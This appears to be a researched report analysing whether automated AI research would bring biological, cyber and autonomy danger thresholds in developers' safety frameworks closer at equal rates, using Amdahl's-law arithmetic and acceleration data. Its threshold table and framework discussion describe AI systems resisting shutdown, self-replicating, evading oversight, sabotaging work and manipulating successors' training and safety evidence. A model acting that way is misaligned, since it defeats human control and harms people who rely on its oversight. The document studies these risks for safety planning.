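# Whether faster AI progress brings biological, cyber and autonomy danger thresholds closer at equal rates

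## What are the danger thresholds, and why would faster AI research bring them closer?

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models publish safety frameworks, which are policies naming the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards each ability requires. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. One such threshold is the ability to help a person with a basic technical education make a known biological weapon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. Google, which owns the laboratory Google DeepMind, also has a framework.

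The frameworks deal mainly with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own against the wishes of the people in charge. They also contain thresholds for AI research automation, which means AI systems doing the work of the people who build them, such as writing training code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. This ability doesn't kill anyone directly, but developers treat it as a danger largely because it could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner. Companies and governments that have to prepare want to know whether all the thresholds would be reached sooner by the same amount, or whether a cyber threshold might arrive years earlier and a biological one only months earlier.

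### Levels, safeguards and current versions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It reaches Critical when it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind, with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before releasing a High model and during development of a Critical one. For every Critical threshold, it must also halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

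The safeguards change as a model moves from research to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a level of security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy, at each of its "critical capability levels". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is looser. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

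These thresholds are company policy, and companies revise them. Anthropic's policy is version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, and Google's is version 3.1, dated April 17, 2026. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company was rewriting it by August 2026, but OpenAI had apparently not published a successor by mid-November. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a companion document for European Union law and does not replace the older framework.

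A company can move a threshold by rewriting its policy, even if the models haven't changed. Anthropic (2026) lists in its policy change log a revision of the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 and a clearer definition of the AI research threshold in April. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. Version 2 also split up what had been a single category for model autonomy. Self-improvement became a "Tracked Category" with High and Critical levels. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became "Research Categories", which have no levels because OpenAI considers its account of how they would cause harm too immature. OpenAI therefore currently has no autonomy threshold in the strict sense, only a description of what it is studying.

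The table below condenses the current wording. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and ML for machine learning. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with other resources, such as the internet. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's labels for its two weapons thresholds. The last column shows whether the decisive work is done on a computer, by a person whom the model helps, or in a physical process that the model completes.

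| Developer | Threshold | What a model must do to reach it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, High | Give novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, so that they can create known threats | Person |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new agent in the top US danger class; or, connected to equipment, complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat with no human intervention | Person, or physical process |
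| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, High | Remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Computer |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, Critical | With tools but no human intervention, find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems; or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | Computer |
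| OpenAI | Self-improvement, High | Have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Person (OpenAI's own researchers) |
| OpenAI | Self-improvement, Critical | Fully automate AI research, as shown by a superhuman research-scientist agent, or by a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Computer |
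| OpenAI | Long-range autonomy (research category) | Carry out a long sequence of actions, enough to realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Mostly computer |
| OpenAI | Autonomous replication and adaptation (research category) | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, get the resources to maintain and scale its own operations, and commit illegal acts that add up to severe harm | Computer, plus resources from outside |
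| Anthropic | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with serious catastrophic potential | Person |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | Stand in for scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could get from design to deployment without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | Person (a team) |
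| Anthropic | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Have heavy reliance placed on it, extensive access to sensitive assets, and moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge, so that it could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe | Computer, plus the access people grant |
| Anthropic | Automated R&D in key domains | Fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams; for AI research, be able to replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or plausibly account for a doubling in the pace of AI progress | Computer, in the case of AI research |
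| Google | CBRN uplift level 1 | Give actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm at severe scale | Person |
| Google | Cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Person |
| Google | Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, with added expected harm at severe scale | Effect on people's beliefs |
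| Google | ML R&D acceleration level 1 | Have contributed to AI development in such a way that AI progress runs substantially faster than its historical rate | Computer |
| Google | ML R&D automation level 1 | Fully automate the work of any Google team that works on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Computer |
| Google | Stealth and situational awareness (a lower, "tracked" level) | Understand its setting and get round basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | Computer |

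### What the thresholds measure

When the decisive work happens on a computer, an evaluator can test a capability almost directly, for example by giving the model a network to break into or a training script to improve. AI research is mostly computer work, which is part of why Anthropic evaluates only AI research for now, even though its automated R&D threshold also covers energy, robotics and weapons development. Anthropic writes that AI research "likely plays to AI systems' current strengths" and is easier to assess than other fields.

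Uplift thresholds depend on whom the model helps and what that help is measured against. OpenAI's High level for biology concerns novices, while Anthropic's CB-2 concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools of 2021, Anthropic measures CB-2 against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google uses a baseline without generative AI. Fixing the baseline in the past keeps the threshold from becoming harder to reach as ordinary tools improve.

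Whatever the baseline, the novice or the team still has to obtain materials and carry out the steps in a wet lab, a laboratory where people or robots handle living or chemical material. The work Anthropic lists under CB-2 runs from agent design through validation and formulation to dissemination, and most of it is done away from a computer. A model's advice could therefore improve a great deal while the team's chance of finishing improved by less.

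Companies can define danger thresholds for the same field differently. OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern what a model automates, while Google's concerns the extra harm people would do with the model's help, which depends on the attackers' skill and how well potential victims defend themselves. Two companies with identical models could therefore reach their cyber thresholds at different times, even if both applied their own rules correctly.

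OpenAI's Critical level for biology is the awkward case, because it joins two tests of different kinds with an "or". An expert who can develop a novel pathogen-class threat with the model's help is enough. So is a model that, once somebody has connected it to laboratory equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle by itself. The date at which a model reaches Critical is thus the earlier of two dates:

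*T*(Critical) = min[*T*(expert uplift), *T*(unaided physical production)]

Suppose faster AI research brought the expert-uplift date forward by several years but barely moved the physical date, which also depends on equipment that can run without people. The Critical level would still arrive early, because expert uplift alone is enough to reach it. Someone who tracked the Critical level as a single date could wrongly conclude that AI was about to manufacture pathogens unaided, when only its advice to experts had improved.

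Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems joins its conditions with "and" instead of "or". Heavy reliance, extensive access and a capacity for subterfuge must all be present, so the threshold is met only when the last of them is. The capacity for subterfuge is a skill of the model, but the other two conditions depend on people's decisions, so Anthropic labels the whole column "Capability or usage threshold". This row is also Anthropic's nearest equivalent to an autonomy threshold, since its *Risk Report* (2026) lists misalignment in high-stakes settings under the heading "Autonomy threat model 1".

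Automating AI research could also bring this threshold closer without speeding up progress. Anthropic expects the danger to apply first to AI systems used heavily inside major AI companies, where they could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety. A company that automates its research puts its models in that position, so they could meet the usage half of the threshold before they become much more capable.

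### The multiplier argument

Developers give reasons for treating research automation as a multiplier of other dangers, though mostly in single sentences scattered through their frameworks. Put together, the argument runs:

1. AI systems come to do a large part of the research that improves AI systems.
2. AI progress speeds up as a result.
3. The abilities described in the other thresholds improve along with AI in general, so models reach those thresholds sooner.
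4. Safeguards, testing and public policy do not speed up by as much, so less time remains to prepare.

It is no longer very controversial that AI systems do a growing part of AI research, but people still disagree about how much they have sped up progress. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But a company can also speed up by hiring more people or buying more chips, and Anthropic was fairly confident in its own August 2026 assessment that the speedup of 2025 came from factors other than AI, as Zinner recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

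METR had more doubts about that assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July 2026 models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic declared its automated R&D threshold met in November, based on expected progress. There is therefore real but imperfect evidence that automation speeds up progress, and people who have seen the internal data still disagree about the size of the effect.

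Anthropic sets its threshold on the pace of progress rather than on how much work is automated because, it notes, doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. OpenAI's threshold for Critical is much higher, a fivefold speedup lasting several months. Google gives no number. The industry therefore has at least two numerical definitions of dangerous acceleration in AI research, and they differ by more than a factor of two.

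Anthropic makes the broadest version of the claim that faster AI research would bring other dangers closer. It writes that AI R&D alone could speed up capability improvements until "all of the threats listed above (and more) develop very quickly". The threats listed are non-novel weapons, novel weapons and misaligned systems, which cover biology and, in effect, autonomy. Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattacks, so the claim includes them only under "and more". This is a little odd, because cyber work and AI research both consist largely of writing and testing code, which makes the link between them look the most natural.

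OpenAI's main concern is that, after a major acceleration, new abilities and dangers could appear faster and faster until its present methods of oversight could no longer find the dangers and deal with them. The risks it names include losing human control of the AI system itself.

Google worries that someone could steal a model that accelerates AI development and, with unrestricted access to it, progress to "yet more powerful models and other critical capabilities". With a model that fully automates the research, they could get far beyond all the other critical levels in a short time. Google adds that they would need adequate computational resources. A stolen model would be much less useful to someone without a data centre, which is one reason to expect that automation would not speed up everybody's progress equally.

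Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, made the same argument more briefly in a post that ETV Bharat carried in November 2026. He wrote that how quickly AI progress is accelerating "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase".

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could speed up its own development, argues that faster AI research would leave less time to address every other risk. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement reflects the same worry. It is an early milestone, by which the company should have made significant progress on the research, operations and security it would need at the Critical level.

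Acceleration is also hard to measure as it happens. Anthropic's October 2026 stock-market filing, which Zinner quotes, warned that the company might not recognise a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". Benchmark scores lag because they describe models whose underlying research is already finished. If progress is fast, a developer may use up some of its remaining time before learning that it has less than it thought. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to address this. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would improve their own successors without people doing the work.

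AI could also speed up defence. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious use of AI, and Anthropic plans to have AI search the logs of its own development work for security threats. But the case for relying on defence is stronger in some fields than in others. Google recommends the same security level for its CBRN and cyber thresholds, for different reasons. In cyber, it expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit some of the damage if a model leaks, while for certain CBRN threats it stresses how hard defences are to build. If Google is right, losing a year of preparation would probably do more harm in biology than in cyber, even if both thresholds came closer by the same amount.

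### Where equal rates come in

These statements support the view that automated AI research would bring other thresholds closer, but they don't support any particular ratio between them. Anthropic writes that the threats would develop "very quickly", OpenAI that capabilities and risks would emerge at a rapidly increasing rate, and Google that an actor could reach them in a short time. All three statements could be true even if a cyber threshold arrived five times sooner than it otherwise would have and a biological one twice as soon. McCandlish's "determines" comes closest to a fixed relation, but he was writing about the overall risk from advanced models, which could double even if individual risks changed at very different rates.

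The wording of some thresholds suggests that faster AI progress may not bring them closer at equal rates. Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D lists weapons development and robotics alongside AI as domains that might each be automated separately, which would be strange if automating AI research were certain to automate the others at the same speed. OpenAI separated self-improvement from long-range autonomy partly because it tests for them with different evaluations. Neither choice proves that the underlying abilities would advance at different rates, but the companies would have had less reason to make these distinctions if they expected equal rates.

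The assumption of equal rates is more likely to enter later, when somebody turns the frameworks into a plan. A planner who learns that AI progress has doubled in pace might halve the rough estimate of years to every threshold. Google may run its evaluations more often, or adjust the warning levels it sets below each threshold, if the rate of progress suggests that its safety margin has become too thin. Its procedure allows the same assumption because it does not specify whether "the rate of progress" means one rate for all dangers or a separate rate for each.

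Halving the time to every threshold assumes that faster AI research would speed up the same share of the remaining work toward a pathogen, a network intrusion and a self-sustaining AI agent. The multiplier argument does not include this assumption. Halving is still a reasonable first guess for someone who knows nothing about how the fields differ.

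## What would it mean for thresholds to come closer at equal rates?

"Equal rates" could mean that progress toward every threshold speeds up by the same factor, for example halving the time left to reach each one. It could also mean that every threshold arrives the same number of months sooner, or only that the thresholds arrive in the same order as before.

Suppose that, at the present pace, one threshold is 6 months away and another is 36 months away. If AI research and everything else needed to reach them then speeds up threefold, they will be 2 and 12 months away. The multiplier is the same for both, but the near threshold has moved 4 months closer and the far one 24.

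If both had moved by 4 months instead, they would arrive in 2 and 32 months. Work toward the near threshold would be three times as fast, and work toward the far one only about 1.1 times as fast. Equal savings are also limited, because a threshold 6 months away can't move 24 months closer.

The claim that faster progress leaves the order of the thresholds unchanged is much weaker than the claim that it brings them closer at equal rates. The order would be the same if two thresholds were reached in 2 and 12 months, in 2 and 32 months, or in 5 and 6 months.

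Strictly speaking, only an equal multiplier is an equal rate, because a rate is a speed. But people who have to prepare usually need to know how many months they have or the order in which the thresholds will arrive. A company that takes 18 months to build a safeguard has plenty of time if the threshold is 36 months away, but will be 6 months late if acceleration brings it to 12. A government that can work on only one danger at a time needs to know which will come first.

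### How a speedup changes a date

Faster AI research shortens only the work that depends on AI research. Someone who drives for an hour to the airport and then flies for an hour would arrive only half an hour sooner on a plane twice as fast, because the drive would still take an hour. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time.

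The same arithmetic works for a threshold. Let *T* be the number of months until models reach it at the present pace. Let *s* be the accelerated share, the part of the remaining work that faster AI research speeds up, measured by the time it takes now. Let *a* be the acceleration factor, which is how many times faster AI research proceeds than it would without automation. The work that speeds up used to take *sT* months and now takes *sT*/*a*. Everything else still takes (1 − *s*)*T* months. Adding the two gives:

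*time* = *T*[(1 − *s*) + *s*/*a*]

The time to reach the threshold falls to *T*/*a* if faster research speeds up all the work (*s* = 1) and stays at *T* if it speeds up none of it (*s* = 0). The multiplier, *T* divided by the new time, depends on *s* and *a* but not on how far away the threshold was. When *a* is the same for every field, thresholds therefore come closer at equal rates only if they have the same *s*.

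The table shows this calculation for three invented thresholds, each 24 months away at the present pace. The shares are illustrative, not estimates for biology, cyber or autonomy.

| Accelerated share (*s*) | Months at *a* = 2 | Months at *a* = 5 | Months at *a* = 10 | Months with unlimited *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 12.6 | 5.8 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 14.4 | 8.6 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 15.4 | 14.4 |

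The slowest threshold takes about one and a half times as long to arrive as the fastest at twofold acceleration, and more than four times as long at tenfold. Going from twofold to tenfold saves another 9 months when *s* is 0.95 but less than 4 months when *s* is 0.4, because most of the remaining time is then spent on work that faster AI research doesn't shorten. Someone who saw the thresholds move closer at similar rates during a mild acceleration could easily conclude that they always would.

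Different shares can also reverse the order in which thresholds arrive. Suppose one threshold is 12 months away with *s* = 0.4 and another is 18 months away with *s* = 0.95. At twofold acceleration they arrive almost together, in 9.6 and 9.5 months. At tenfold acceleration the first arrives in 7.7 months and the second in 2.6.

The formula assumes that *a* stays constant, which is unlikely if automation is still spreading. Suppose AI research continues at its ordinary pace for 6 months, then speeds up threefold. A threshold 6 months away doesn't move, while one 36 months away arrives after 16 months (6 at the old pace, then 30 months of work in 10), even if faster research speeds up all the work toward both. So thresholds can come closer at unequal rates simply because some lie beyond the date the acceleration begins.

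### Work that takes as long as before

This form of Amdahl's law assumes that steps happen one after another. If some steps can run at the same time, faster AI research may not bring a threshold closer at all. For example, reaching a threshold might take 14.4 months of fixed work and 9.6 months of work that AI can speed up. Done one after the other, the two take 24 months, and twofold acceleration cuts this to 19.2, as in the bottom row of the table. Done at the same time, they take 14.4 months whatever the value of *a*, because the fixed work finishes last even without acceleration.

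If the lengths are swapped, so that 14.4 months of the work can speed up and 9.6 months cannot, acceleration helps at first. Once *a* reaches 1.5, both parts take 9.6 months, and further acceleration brings the threshold no closer. Estimating *s* for a real threshold therefore requires measuring the share along the longest chain of steps that must wait for one another, not just counting how much of the work happens on computers.

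Nuclear weapons are probably the clearest example of a small *s*. A bomb needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium) that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Physicists have understood the basic principles since the 1940s, so lack of knowledge is not the main obstacle for most countries. To make its own fissile material, a country has to build large industrial plants and run them, usually for years, and other governments may notice and try to stop it. Even in the Manhattan Project, when the physics was new, the United States spent most of the money on the Oak Ridge and Hanford plants that made the material, and only a small part on the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bombs.

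Suppose a country is ten years from a weapon and faster AI research would speed up a tenth of the remaining work. Tenfold acceleration would save about 11 months. AI might help engineers design a better plant, which would raise *s* somewhat, but people would still have to build the plant and run tonnes of uranium through it.

Google's framework puts nuclear and biological weapons under one threshold, although the two may have very different values of *s*. That threshold could arrive early because of biology, while the nuclear danger came hardly any closer.

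The fixed part can also shrink. Robots, for example, might do some physical work faster than people do, which would change *s* itself.

### Why more productive researchers may not double the pace

Anthropic calculates in a footnote to its policy how much growth doubling the pace of progress would require. If a company triples its computing power in an ordinary year and also triples the efficiency of its algorithms, so that they need a third as much computing power for the same result, its effective scale grows ninefold. These gains multiply from year to year, so a company that doubles its pace has to fit two ordinary years of growth into one, which is roughly a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, increase.

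AI assistance for researchers mainly affects the algorithms. If it let them make two years of algorithmic progress in one, efficiency would rise ninefold while computing power still only tripled. The combined gain would be 27-fold, which is a year and a half of ordinary progress. To reach 81-fold, or two years of ordinary progress, without computing power growing any faster, researchers would have to improve the algorithms 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. In Anthropic's example, then, doubling the overall pace means tripling the pace of algorithmic research.

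Doubling researchers' productivity may not double the pace of algorithmic research, because improvements tend to become harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses rough figures in which algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. If companies have needed ever more effort to keep up a steady pace, a single doubling of effort won't double the pace for good. In the simplest version of this model, with no help from AI, the pace eventually returns to what it was, leaving efficiency twice as high as it would have been, a gain worth seven or eight months of progress.

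Amdahl's law also applies within the research process. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists designing improvements, writing evaluations, building infrastructure, catching bugs and merging successful ideas into a large training run, and any of these can hold up the rest. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. At Anthropic, human code review already became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

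Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts". If training a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls by 45%, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. It can never become more than twice as efficient unless AI also improves the other process. Progress could look dramatic for a while and then stall, even though AI was still getting better at the process it could help with.

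### Computing power as a shared limit

Researchers with ten times as many ideas still need chips to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Some algorithmic improvements also help only at large scale. In an extreme case the paper describes, better algorithms stop helping once a company lacks the computing power to use them. OpenAI calls computing power "another gating factor" and thinks it may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

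A shortage of chips would probably make the thresholds arrive later and closer together, because it would lower *a* for every field and leave each field's *s* unchanged. Suppose the shortage held acceleration to threefold when it would otherwise have been tenfold. The three thresholds in the table would arrive in 8.8, 11.2 and 17.6 months instead of 3.5, 6.7 and 15.4. The threshold with *s* = 0.95 would be delayed by more than 5 months, and the one with *s* = 0.4 by only about 2. The slowest would then take twice as long as the fastest, down from more than four times as long.

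This assumes that companies keep dividing their chips in the same way, but a company that held back one dangerous line of research might use the same chips to speed up another. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, after early evidence of critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power OpenAI gave to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but increased use on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

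Companies' ability to monitor their models may be a shared limit, as computing power is. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how confident companies are in that monitoring. A company that paused training because it could no longer tell what its models were doing would delay cyber, biological and autonomous abilities together.

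### How much has AI research sped up?

Public benchmarks measure what a model can do, but they can't show how much it speeds up its developer's research, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out. Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from the companies themselves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the extent and ultimate effects of automation as still uncertain, and proposes measures that companies could track.

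Anthropic has since published one, its R&D Automation Index. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, the company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, then sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model rated each kind from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (fully autonomous).

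Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading (AL4) means the model does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, the model does large parts of a task under close direction. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none of it was fully autonomous.

These are big changes for six months, although Claude models did the rating, which is a weakness. But the index measures who does the work, not how fast the research goes. If the 26% of work that Claude leads used to take 26% of the time and now takes none, while everything else goes at the old speed, research as a whole would be about 1.35 times as fast. If 90% of the work goes twice as fast and the rest doesn't change, the overall speedup would be about 1.8 times.

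OpenAI's figures have a similar problem. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. This measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved, though Kahn describes it as more than three days of research output for each day that people work. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot. It expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these numbers.

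In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In August, Anthropic said that AI made its internal research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI and says the model is far from able to replace the company's researchers.

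According to the system card, outside testing agreed with the September finding. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks during ten business days of access. It assessed whether AI had dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic during the model's development, and whether using the model would do so now. METR received no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit its summary, and METR did not assess whether the model met any particular threshold. The testing is useful support for that finding but hardly an independent measurement of *a*.

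Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on expected progress, so the declaration doesn't contradict the September finding. Anthropic measures the doubling against both the pace it would otherwise have expected and the fastest pace it has seen without much help from AI over at least three generations of models. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace in a year is the strongest later figure, but it includes the effects of extra staff and chips. On this evidence, *a* was probably between 1 and 2 in September and may have approached 2 since.

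Whether *a* will keep rising depends on a feedback loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models do more research, and that research produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when an input changes by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop. If the result is greater than 1, after allowing for improvements becoming harder to find, progress keeps accelerating even if the company adds no staff or chips.

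To estimate the strength of the loop, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to research effort, so this link has a strength of 1. From the relation between computing power and scores, they estimate the strength of the link from efficiency to capability at about 6.5. The loop then sustains itself if

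1 × *r* × 6.5 > 1

where *r* is the proportional gain in research effort from one extra point on the index. So *r* has to be more than about 15%.

One estimate of the actual productivity gain per point compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a 2026 survey, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, so the feedback loop appears too weak to sustain itself. The engineers very likely overestimated their gains, so the true figure is probably lower. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points have probably added more than the early ones.

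The result is also sensitive to the assumed growth in algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but one of the estimates they list is tenfold for the whole development process. Changing only that figure lowers the required *r* to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the requirement again, and effort may well be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. The calculation is therefore better evidence that the loop is getting stronger than that it is still too weak.

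A feedback loop can also cross this line before anyone notices. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When the ratio is above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next, although the acceleration may not be visible yet. Progress can be fast even when the ratio is below 1, for example because a company is buying more chips. A measurement of *a* today is therefore a poor guide to its value in two years.

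The acceleration might also differ between fields. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate on tasks that a computer can easily check, such as software and mathematics, than on all kinds of tasks. If so, using one value of *a* for all thresholds would be too simple, and thresholds with the same *s* could still come closer at different rates.

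For now, *a* is probably no higher than about 2, so even large differences in *s* would be hard to detect. Two thresholds 24 months away, with *s* values of 0.95 and 0.4, would arrive less than seven months apart. Companies release new models every few months and disagree about what counts as crossing a threshold, so that gap could easily go unnoticed.

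## Do AI capabilities in different fields rise together?

If a single underlying ability determined how well AI models do at everything, faster AI research would improve them in every field at once, and one value of *a* would work for all the thresholds. A fair amount of evidence supports something like this. A model that scores well on one benchmark (a standard set of test problems) usually scores well on others that look quite different.

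Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly benchmarks rank AI models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median for all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Correlations were nearly as high for pairs from different categories, such as maths and coding (0.68), as for pairs from the same category (0.79).

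### Reducing many scores to one number

Researchers often use principal component analysis to look for a shared ability behind models' benchmark scores. They give each benchmark a weight and add up each model's weighted scores to get one number, choosing the weights that make this number vary as much as possible between models. If the benchmarks had nothing in common, no single number would capture much of the variation in scores.

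Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single component captures about half of the variation in models' benchmark scores, with positive weights on every benchmark. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Other studies have found more than one factor. The *ADELE technical blog* mentions a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a newer one that found eight. The number depends partly on which tests researchers include and how small a factor they count.

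The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate the strength of the feedback loop, is probably the best-known attempt to put general ability on one scale. Models from different years rarely take the same tests, because old benchmarks become too easy and new ones would have been hopeless for old models. Epoch AI therefore borrows item response theory, a method from education for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

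*score* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the slope, which is how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model with *C* equal to *D* should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the known scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same general progress can therefore raise scores much more on one test than on another.

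If progress on the index doubled in pace, models would reach any given score in half the time, whatever the slopes of the individual tests. Different slopes therefore don't by themselves bring thresholds closer at unequal rates. If one number determined every capability, the time to every threshold that depends only on the model would shrink by the same factor.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, write that a single number cannot cleanly capture what models can do. They chose one for simplicity, and it works surprisingly well. They used the index to predict METR's time horizons, which measure how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons, compared with 62% for the median individual benchmark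 with enough data.

A perfect index of this kind could justify using the same *a* for every threshold. But it would give no information about *s*, because it measures the model and leaves out whatever people still have to do after the model has helped them.

### Tests of dangerous knowledge

The benchmarks in the index mostly cover code, maths, science questions and general reasoning, so dangerous abilities need to be checked separately for the same pattern. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked hazardous knowledge in *Safetywashing*. They scored the general capability of 26 chat models using the first principal component of results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then compared these scores with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity.

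More capable models answered more questions about hazardous material correctly in all three fields. The correlations were very similar, at −0.88 for biology, −0.81 for chemistry and −0.86 for cyber. They are negative only because Ren and colleagues reversed the WMDP scores so that a higher score meant a safer model.

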